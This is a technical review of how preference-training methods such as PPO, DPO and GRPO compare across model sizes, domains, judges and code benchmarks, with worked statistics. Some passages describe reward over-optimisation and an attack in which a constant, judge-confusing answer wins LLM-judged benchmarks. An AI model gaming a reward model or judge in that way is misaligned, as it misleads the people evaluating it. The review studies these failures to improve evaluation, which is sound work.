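The accuracy of the 1B reward models did not reveal the seed variation in PPO, since its standard deviation between seeds was only 0.2 points. But these models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8B reward models and 77% for the 6.9B ones. Seed variation in PPO may therefore be worst when the reward model is small.

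One ranking did hold at all three model sizes and on all four seeds. Huang and colleagues found that reward models predicted held-out human choices better than the implicit rewards of DPO models trained on the same pairs in the same order. This agrees with the experiments by Shi and Swamy and their colleagues. However, Huang and colleagues trained DPO with the reward model's learning rate, which may not have suited it. Their result also concerns how well models rank responses, which Tang and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how well models write them.

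### Rankings in and out of domain

A method might look best only on prompts like those in its training data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this for SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also tested models trained on engineering questions with cooking questions, and models trained on cybercrime requests with requests involving violence.

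The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-5 nano preferred to a human-written reference. The preference pairs always came from Reddit, but the SFT data sometimes included news.

| Base model | SFT data | Method | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reddit | DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama | Reddit | GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama | Reddit | PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama | Reddit and news | DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% |
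| Llama | Reddit and news | GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama | Reddit and news | PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| OLMo | Reddit and news | DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% |
| OLMo | Reddit and news | GRPO | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| OLMo | Reddit and news | PPO | 46.3% | 42.9% |

When SFT used only Reddit data, DPO led GRPO by 27 points on Reddit, but the three methods finished within two points of each other on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much and that GRPO is more robust, because its score dropped by only 3.8 points between domains while DPO's dropped by 31.8. But GRPO's drop was smaller mainly because its Reddit summaries were much worse than DPO's to begin with, and its news summaries were barely better. When the SFT data covered both domains, DPO won in both, on both base models.

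This ranking is nearly the opposite of Xu and colleagues', but PPO may have trained badly here. On Reddit, it lowered Llama's win rate from 59.6% after SFT to 44.3%. PPO's learning rate was a tenth of DPO's, and the study doesn't report how much results varied between seeds.

The other tests separate the methods less clearly. On cooking questions, the untrained Llama model won 61.4% of comparisons and the DPO model trained on engineering questions won 61.5%, a gap too small to rank them. On the safety test with OLMo and no SFT stage, 76.5% of KTO's responses to requests involving violence were safe, compared with 58.1% of DPO's.

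Changing the data reordered the methods again. One set of runs used new summaries of the news articles, written by Llama 3.3 70B, as the preferred responses. Llama 3.1 scored 83.4% on news with SFT alone, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO, 80.2% with GRPO and 78.5% with DPO. DPO thus fell from first place to below SFT alone. Good examples from the right domain mattered more than the choice among these methods.

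### Replications on dialogue

The most consistent ranking on dialogue comes from Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts. The preference pairs for DPO came from the model's own responses. Half of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Each cell in the table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks, first without reasoning and then with it. One benchmark allows negative scores.

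| Starting point | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, after SFT | 19.3 / 21.7 | 25.2 / 25.2 | 32.1 / 35.4 |
| Qwen base, after SFT | 19.0 / 25.7 | 26.5 / 29.4 | 31.0 / 34.7 |
| Llama Instruct, after SFT | 26.1 / 30.1 | 37.4 / 42.7 | 35.8 / 44.0 |
| Qwen Instruct, after SFT | 21.3 / 26.9 | 28.6 / 34.3 | 31.8 / 39.2 |
| Llama base, no SFT | −24.0 / −21.1 | 7.3 / 13.4 | 9.8 / 15.6 |
| Qwen base, no SFT | 0.9 / 3.7 | −22.0 / −19.4 | 23.5 / 29.0 |

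GRPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, and PPO beat DPO in ten. The two exceptions are the Qwen models without SFT, where PPO hardly changed the starting model's score, apparently because it failed to start learning. DPO had a similar failure on Llama, so without SFT, whether PPO or DPO ranks higher depends on which of them failed.

The ranking changes on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Bhaskar and colleagues report IFEval scores for the eight pairs of models that started from SFT. DPO beat GRPO in seven of them, and its average lead across all eight was 8.3 points. Optimising harder for a reward model's score seems to have made GRPO's models somewhat less precise at following instructions. The same runs can therefore favour either GRPO or DPO for dialogue, depending on the benchmark.

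The large chat gap also conflicts with the near-tie between GRPO and online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The results may differ because of how often DPO received fresh pairs, since offline DPO also fell far behind in their study. Which of the two near-tied methods scored higher on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. GRPO led with GPT-4o as judge but trailed online DPO by 3.7 points with an older GPT-4. Their standard errors on maths come from 50 sampled answers per problem, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

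### Replications on code

Evidence about size and seeds is much more limited for code. In Xu and colleagues' APPS runs, PPO did slightly worse than SFT at 7B but did well at 34B, so size can matter there too.

As with the early leaderboards, the scores of released models are weak evidence about training methods. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists HumanEval results alongside each model's training method. Two models trained with PPO, Qwen2-72B and Gemma 2 27B, scored 86.0% and 51.8%. Mixtral 8×22B, trained with DPO, fell between them at 76.2%. The survey still attributes Mixtral's lower score on MBPP to DPO.

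The closest controlled evidence is for POLPO, another comparison-based method, introduced in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). POLPO learns from comparisons between sampled programs based on the tests they pass. It beat GRPO on MBPP and introductory APPS problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In a separate experiment with a Qwen2.5 coding model, it tied with GRPO on HumanEval and did better on three other benchmarks. Learning from comparisons can therefore work well on code, at least for small models, but these results don't show how DPO would perform.

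### How far each ranking extends

| Ranking | Where it has held | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Online above offline training with the same loss | Summarisation, dialogue and maths, on T5, Pythia and Llama models up to 11B | Two-word summaries and word-overlap rewards, where the gap nearly vanished |
| Reward model above DPO's implicit reward at ranking responses | Summarisation on Pythia, 1B to 6.9B, with four seeds; helpfulness and safety on GPT-2 | No reversal in these experiments |
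| PPO above DPO | Dialogue on Llama and Tülu 2, 7B to 13B; ten of 12 chat comparisons at 7B to 8B | Filtered SafeRLHF data; Reddit summaries; Qwen without SFT |
| GRPO above DPO | All 12 chat comparisons at 7B to 8B; GSM8K at 1.5B | IFEval; Reddit summaries; GSM8K at 0.5B; some chat tests against online DPO |
| PPO above iterative DPO on code | Code Llama, 13B and 34B | PPO without its three added techniques |

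The first two rankings, which compare parts of a method (the source of the responses and the form of the reward), have the widest support. The rankings of whole methods cover fewer models and have more exceptions. The code ranking comes from one research group and one model family. None of the experiments behind these rankings trained a language model with more than 34 billion parameters.

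## Measuring dialogue quality

No program can check whether a chat response is good, so comparisons on dialogue rely on a reward model that took no part in training, a language model acting as judge, or human raters. These methods can give conflicting results for the same models. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* uses two of them to evaluate its HH-RLHF models. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the models' answers, and for 100 queries GPT-4 compared their answers with the dataset's preferred responses and with the SFT model's answers.

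| Measure | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant score | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Win–tie–loss against preferred responses | 55–21–24 | 55–18–27 | 57–21–22 |
| Win–tie–loss against SFT model | 53–31–16 | 54–33–13 | 58–29–13 |

Reward-model scores differ clearly between plain DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, but the GPT-4 results are nearly the same for all three. Moving from plain to iterative DPO raised the reward-model score by 0.067 but won no more of the GPT-4 comparisons against the preferred responses. With only 100 queries, the GPT-4 evaluation could easily miss a real improvement. The reward model may also have overstated the improvement, because iterative DPO and PPO both train on a reward model's scores and plain DPO does not.

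### Scores from a held-out reward model

A held-out reward model measures how well a response matches the preferences in its own training labels. It takes little compute and can score every test prompt, so chance differences between prompts largely average out. Averaging does not remove the model's systematic errors, and PPO can exploit any errors that the training reward model shares.

Xu and colleagues note that they did not use the OpenAssistant model during training. But its model card, *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, lists six sources of training data, including a tenth of a dataset labelled "anthropic_rlhf". This is almost certainly HH-RLHF, which also supplied the labels for PPO's reward model, and a tenth of it would be about 17,000 pairs. The scorer is therefore less independent than it looks, although most of its sources are different and it is built on Pythia, while the models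 it scored were Llama models.

The base model matters because reward models can inherit errors from pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, these reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points.

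Eisenstein and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one that one reward model ranked highest, and scored it with the other reward models. Those from a different pretraining run gave it much lower scores than those from the same run. Two reward models from different runs ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how it will score responses selected for their high scores from another reward model.

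Averaging several scorers reduces only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit theoretically, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw it in practice. Ensembles of reward models did not stop their assistant models from overusing formulaic answer formats after training for helpfulness.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against an imperfect reward. They replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then ran PPO against them. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell.

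With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under PPO closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d^* = a/b - 1$, where the score is $b\,d^*$. On this curve, a model at four times the peak's KL divergence has kept 61% of its best gain. At 7.4 times, it has lost all of it. A held-out scorer that shares the proxy's errors could miss much of this decline.

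In extreme cases, the output is unusable. Spangher and colleagues warn that some of their models earned artificially high rewards after collapsing into repeated outputs, and they include a "summary" that repeats one word fragment dozens of times.

More preference data delays the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much real reward any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL budget of $K$:

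$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, a dataset of 17,000 comparisons allows a gain of at most 4.6 standard deviations, and one of 170,000 allows 5.0, so ten times as many labels raise the limit by only about a tenth. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation adds little true reward.

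The theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, which is a big simplification. But its square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variance in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train with PPO or DPO. The upper limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons, including direct training on them.

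DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third reward-free loss at seven values of $\beta$. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of an epoch. Gao's formula fitted the results well when the win rate replaced the gold score. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest IPO model showed little or none of it.

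Results from both PPO and DPO can peak and then get worse with further optimisation, so it helps to plot them against KL divergence, as Tang, Guo and colleagues did for online and offline training. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. PPO needed a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, to reach similar scores.

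### Judges and the order of answers

A judge model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A method's win rate is how often the judge picks its response, so it depends on the judge model and the instructions it is given. The judge's training data may be unrelated to the preference pairs in the experiment, which makes it a useful check on a held-out reward model.

Judges often have a position bias. Zheng, Pang and colleagues observed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that GPT-4 tends to favour the response shown first. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties.

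The instructions let GPT-4 answer only "A" or "B", so all 28 ties in the direct comparison of PPO with DPO must be prompts where GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order changed. With both orders counted, PPO won on 42 prompts, tied on 28 and lost on 30. If GPT-4 favoured the first answer in every tie, asking in only one order could have changed the winner. PPO would have won 70–30 with its answer first, and DPO would have won 58–42 with its answer first.

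### Length

A preference for long answers is harder to remove than position bias, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't affect it. Zheng and colleagues reproduce figures showing that GPT-4 chose the longer response 68% of the time, while people judging the same responses chose it 64% of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of PPO's success comes from length. They trained Llama 7B models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic labels). They sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band, to separate gains at a fixed length from gains from longer responses. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response's length was to a target. A simulated panel of annotators, built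 from OpenAI models, judged the results against the SFT model.

| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO win rate | Length-only win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that did not measure quality did about as well as a learned reward model on all three datasets. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

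Judges may favour longer answers partly because they contain useful detail. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO, with nearly the same win rate. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the length-only model from padding its answers with repetition, so its answers became more descriptive.

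The reward models are harder to defend as measures of dialogue quality. On WebGPT, the standard one predicted 61.5% of human choices, and its scores correlated with response length at 0.72. After the training data was balanced so that length no longer predicted the label, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

Length bias can also favour DPO, which picks up a preference for long answers from its training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that small models and those with a tight KL budget relied on length most. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation. A judge biased towards long answers favours whichever method writes more, so a comparison should always report response lengths. Xu and colleagues do not report them for HH-RLHF, although they limited PPO's responses to 256 tokens during training,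 which leaves less room for very long answers.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

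$$\Pr(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(\Delta/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The model's overall quality relative to the baseline is $\theta$. The difference in length between the two answers is $\Delta$, its standard deviation is $s$, and the effect of length on the verdict is $\phi$. The $\tanh$ function flattens out for large differences, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly it affects this model. After fitting the regression, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

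Suppose a model is as good as the baseline but always writes answers one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient $\phi$ is 1. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(\tanh 1) = \sigma(0.76) = 68\%$. Removing the length term gives a win rate of $\sigma(0) = 50\%$.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting the baseline model to be concise or detailed. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

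The correction changed the ranking of at least one well-known DPO model. A Mistral model that Snorkel trained with DPO, using the best of 16 sampled answers, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were nearly twice as long. After correction, the DPO model scored 30.0% and Opus 40.4%.

The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO between 23% and 29% by changing only the length the model was told to aim for. This 6-point range is larger than many published differences between training methods. The correction may also remove too much, since longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more. It adjusts only for length, so a judge's preference for lists or a confident tone still affects the score.

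### A constant answer that wins

Zheng and colleagues showed that a model can get high scores from a judge without producing good responses. They built "null models" that return the same text whatever the prompt. Text that simply praised itself won under 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Text designed to confuse the judge about which material to compare had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%. The best result on the verified leaderboard at the time was 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

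The length correction made the problem slightly worse. Because the constant answer was short, the correction raised its win rate by almost 10 points. Two simple defences also failed. Publishing only paraphrases of the judge's instructions did not stop an attack developed on those paraphrases, and a filter for improbable text missed at least one version of the attack.

Although nobody comparing PPO with DPO would submit a null model, the attack matters for such comparisons because reinforcement learning optimises for whatever scores well. If the judge, or a reward model with similar weaknesses, supplies the training signal, the trained model may learn to exploit some of those weaknesses without anyone intending it. A high win rate cannot rule this out without somebody reading the answers.

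Researchers continued to compare training methods on these benchmarks after the attack became public. In 2025, Sun et al. and Lanchantin et al. both reported results on AlpacaEval 2.0. Some teams also used other measures. Lanchantin et al. scored Arena-Hard with two judges, which revealed a disagreement over GRPO and online DPO, and Bhaskar et al. added IFEval, which is scored by a program. Extra measures make a false result easier to notice, but they don't make the original judge harder to fool.

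### Is 42 wins to 30 a real difference?

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison needs enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from chance. PPO's 42 wins, 28 ties and 30 losses against DPO can be checked with a sign test, which leaves out the ties because they favour neither model. If the two models were equally good, each of the 72 decided prompts would be like a coin toss, and PPO would be expected to win 36, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{72}/2 = 4.2$. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 30, in either direction, would then occur about 20% of the time (p ≈ 0.2).

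PPO won 58% of the decided prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 70%. This is weak evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal, because the interval includes both a slight disadvantage for PPO and a large lead.

How many prompts would settle it? Let $q$ be PPO's true share of decided prompts, here $42/72 = 0.583$. The number of decided prompts needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is

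$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 280$$

Since only 72% of prompts produced a decision, the test needs about $280/0.72 \approx 390$ prompts. With 100 prompts, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size was about 30%.

The comparison with iterative DPO was closer, at 36 wins, 36 ties and 28 losses for PPO (p ≈ 0.4). Detecting a true split of that size would take about 780 prompts. More prompts would measure these particular trained models more precisely, but would not show whether retraining with a different seed would produce the same winner.

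### What a 70% accurate judge does to a win rate

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge is right 70% of the time. Suppose its errors are symmetric, meaning equally likely whichever model deserves to win, and that a method truly wins 60% of comparisons. The judge credits it with 70% of those wins and, by mistake, with 30% of its losses:

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

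A judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by $2a - 1$, which is 0.4 here. The better method still leads on average, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 4.

A smaller lead takes many more prompts to detect. Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, based on a calculation meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That is about the right number if the true win rate is 60% and the judge is perfect. If the win rate appears as 54%, 200 prompts give only about a 20% chance of detecting the lead, and an 80% chance would require around 1,200.

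The reported results suggest that the judge's errors are not symmetric. If a judge with 70% accuracy were equally likely to err in either direction, even a model that deserved to win every comparison would average a 70% win rate, but GRPO scored 75% on summarisation. Chance could explain this only if GRPO's summaries were almost never worse than the SFT model's.

A second judge, with 2 billion parameters, also scored the algorithms. No algorithm scored lower with the larger judge, and even DQN, the weakest on summarisation, rose from 32% to 35%. A judge that was simply more accurate should have moved good algorithms further above 50% and bad ones further below, so the larger judge seems to favour trained models over the SFT model in general. A shift that applies to every method does little harm to a comparison between them. Online DPO beat PPO by 8 and 10 points on the two tasks with the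 smaller judge, and by 11 and 10 with the larger one.

Errors that depend on the method are more dangerous, because they can reverse a result. Imagine a judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer is the longer one, but only 50% of the time when it is the shorter one. Over a balanced set of pairs, its accuracy is still 70%. Now let PPO always write the longer answer and truly win 45% of comparisons. The judge reports

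$$0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

PPO appears to win easily, even though people would slightly prefer DPO. Adding more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. A single accuracy figure for a judge is therefore not enough to establish whether a comparison is reliable.

### Human ratings

Human ratings come closest to measuring what preference training is meant to improve, so researchers usually judge other metrics against them. Xu and colleagues also had people compare the HH-RLHF models, with four raters for each pair.

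| Comparison | GPT-4: PPO wins–ties–losses | People: PPO wins–ties–losses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | 42–28–30 | 45–26–29 | 60% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | 36–36–28 | 38–29–33 | 61% |

GPT-4's totals are very similar to the raters' because many of their disagreements cancel out, but the two gave the same verdict on only about 60% of individual prompts. Two judges who chose independently among the three outcomes, with these same totals, would agree about 35% of the time, so 60% is better than chance but far from reliable.

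People preferred PPO to DPO a little more strongly than GPT-4 did, though the sign test gives p ≈ 0.08. The human and GPT-4 results are not independent, since both judged the same answers. Raters were nearly evenly split between PPO and iterative DPO (p ≈ 0.6).

Human raters also disagree with one another. In the AlpacaEval data, which has four human judgements for each of about 650 examples, a single person matched the majority 65.7% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 69.2% of the time. GPT-4 can match the majority more often than an individual does because it is more consistent. Its variance in the same data was 14.6, against 34.3 for people, but its bias was 28.4, while human bias is zero by definition. Using more raters averages out much of their disagreement, but asking GPT-4 the same question many times does not remove its bias.

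The 70% figure that Spangher and colleagues reported in 2025 is close to GPT-4's figure on AlpacaEval. The two figures come from different tasks and different kinds of judge, so we can't tell from them whether judges have improved. A judge's accuracy also depends on how different the two answers are, and answers from well-tuned PPO and DPO models may be quite similar.

A human panel may favour whichever method writes longer answers, because raters tend to choose them. Raters can also miss errors that take time to check. PPO trains a model to score highly on a learned model of such judgements, so it may produce answers that look good on a quick reading, and raters who read quickly would score those answers well. Asking raters to check facts, or using raters with relevant expertise, would be a better test than collecting more quick votes.

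### Which combinations are convincing

Agreement between two measures of dialogue quality is useful evidence only to the extent that their errors have different causes. A held-out reward model trained on the same labels as PPO's reward model adds little information beyond the training reward. Adding a judge helps more, but not if the judge and the held-out reward model both favour long answers and one method produces much longer answers than the other.

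The most practical combination is a judge on a large set of prompts and people on a random sample of them. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and the results should include response lengths and a length-controlled win rate. The human sample then makes it possible to measure the judge's errors separately for each method. Let $u$ be the probability that the judge picks PPO when people prefer PPO, and $v$ the probability that it picks PPO when people prefer DPO. If the judge's win rate for PPO is $w$, the corrected estimate is

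$$\frac{w - v}{u - v}$$

For the length-biased judge above, $u = 0.9$, $v = 0.5$ and $w = 0.68$, which recovers the true 45%. The estimate becomes unstable when $u$ and $v$ are close, because the judge's verdicts are then only weakly related to human preferences. Estimating $u$ and $v$ reliably probably requires several hundred human comparisons.

A separate reward model, with different training data and a different base model, is still useful for tracking a run. If the training reward keeps rising while the separate model's score or the judge's win rate falls, the model being trained is probably past its peak. Researchers should use a measure like these on validation prompts to pick each method's checkpoint, and save the human test for the end.

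By these standards, the HH-RLHF experiment moderately supports the claim that PPO produced better dialogue than plain DPO. PPO did better under the reward model, GPT-4 and human evaluation, but neither set of direct comparisons was large enough to be conclusive, and the effect of answer length is unknown. PPO's lead over iterative DPO depends almost entirely on the OpenAssistant score, which is not enough to show that PPO's answers were better.

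## Measuring code generation

Code can be scored by running it, which avoids the bias of judges who favour long answers. Each benchmark problem comes with tests that pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give, and a model's program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, according to *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024). This scoring takes few resources and is repeatable, but a ranking can still depend on how many attempts each model gets, how thorough the tests are, and whether the problems were in its training data.

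### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. Generating exactly $k$ programs and checking them gives a noisy answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a better method, which is to generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

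The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. Suppose a model writes ten programs and two are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them contain neither correct program, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252 = 77.8\%$. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Substituting the observed success rate for $p$ in $1 - (1 - p)^5$ underestimates pass@5 on average. For the observed rate of 20%, this method gives $1 - 0.8^5 = 67.2\%$. If the true success rate is 10% and the model writes ten programs per problem, the method gives an average pass@5 of 35%, while the formula above averages 41%, the true value.

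As $k$ grows, pass@$k$ increasingly favours models that can solve a wider range of problems over models that solve fewer problems more reliably. For example, if model A solves each problem in half of the benchmark 40% of the time and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 5% of the time, A leads by 20% to 5% at $k=1$ and by 50% to 40% at $k=10$, but B leads by 99% to 50% at $k=100$.

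### Filtering 1,000 programs down to ten

The CodeContests measure, 10@1k, also depends on how well a system picks which programs to submit. The software chooses the ten submissions by running all 1,000 programs on the public tests in the problem description. Suppose five of the 1,000 are correct. Ten programs picked at random would include a correct one about 5% of the time. If only 25 programs pass the public tests, including the five correct ones, ten picked at random from those 25 would include a correct one 94% of the time.

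Filtering the generated programs raised the solve rate considerably in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. On what appear to be the same validation problems, the SFT model solved 0.9% with ten unfiltered programs per problem and 10.3% with ten filtered ones. PPO's solve rate rose from 6.8% to 19.7%.

A better selection step can also change which system leads. AlphaCode scored 21.0% on the validation set, ahead of the PPO model, when it used clustering to choose its ten submissions. Without clustering it scored 16.9%, behind PPO.

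### A ranking that changes with k

The PPO ablation by Xu and colleagues contains a real case of a reversal. The table shows their CodeContests results for Code Llama 34B.

| Training | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 5.1% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
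| + moving reference policy | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

Plain PPO beats SFT at $k=10$ and $k=100$ but loses at $k=1{,}000$. Filtering can only select from the programs a model has generated, so PPO's 10@1k score can be at most 7.7%, against 10.3% for SFT. PPO therefore beats SFT when the ten submissions are random but would lose when they are filtered.

The score differences come from only a few problems. The percentages all fit whole numbers of the 117 validation problems, with plain PPO ahead of SFT by 5 to 1 at $k=10$ and SFT ahead by 14 to 9 at $k=1{,}000$. Even if the lower-scoring model solved no problem that the other missed, a sign test would give p-values of 0.125 and 0.06. The unbiased estimator would rarely produce whole numbers at $k=10$ or $k=100$, so the team probably counted successes in a single draw.

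When $k$ rose from 10 to 1,000, plain PPO solved only four more problems, while SFT solved 13 more. Plain PPO's programs for a given problem were probably very similar. The full PPO recipe beat SFT at all three values of $k$, so it did not have this weakness.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's range?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of reversal much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. On maths, code and visual problems, the trained models did better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them at larger $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but teaches it no new kinds of reasoning.

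For code, they tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR training on about 12,000 programming problems. In one stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, they list 23 as solved by the starting model and 20 by the trained one. Both models solved 19 of these, leaving four solved only by the starting model and one solved only by the trained model, a difference that could easily be chance. Their argument depends much more on the full curves, which show the same pattern on many benchmarks.

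The effect grew with training in their maths experiments. The table gives results on 821 held-out problems.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a comparison of algorithms that used the 150-step GRPO model, PPO reached 26.8% at $k=1$ and 69.2% at $k=256$. PPO had by then more than doubled the model's score at $k=1$, with no measurable drop at $k=256$.

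*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reproduced the main finding with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues and argues that, without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights answers the model already samples.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute what the falling curves mean. They point out that training usually gives a model about eight attempts per problem. A single success suggests a success rate of 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 100%. Even if the true rate is 1%, pass@256 is 92%. Further training on such a problem can barely raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on fewer answers, which can make other problems harder to solve. In their maths experiments, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised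 pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The total can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary training made some initially unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates can only lower the probability of failed answers, because there are no successful ones to reinforce. Pass/fail GRPO and DPO would get no signal from a group of attempts that all failed.

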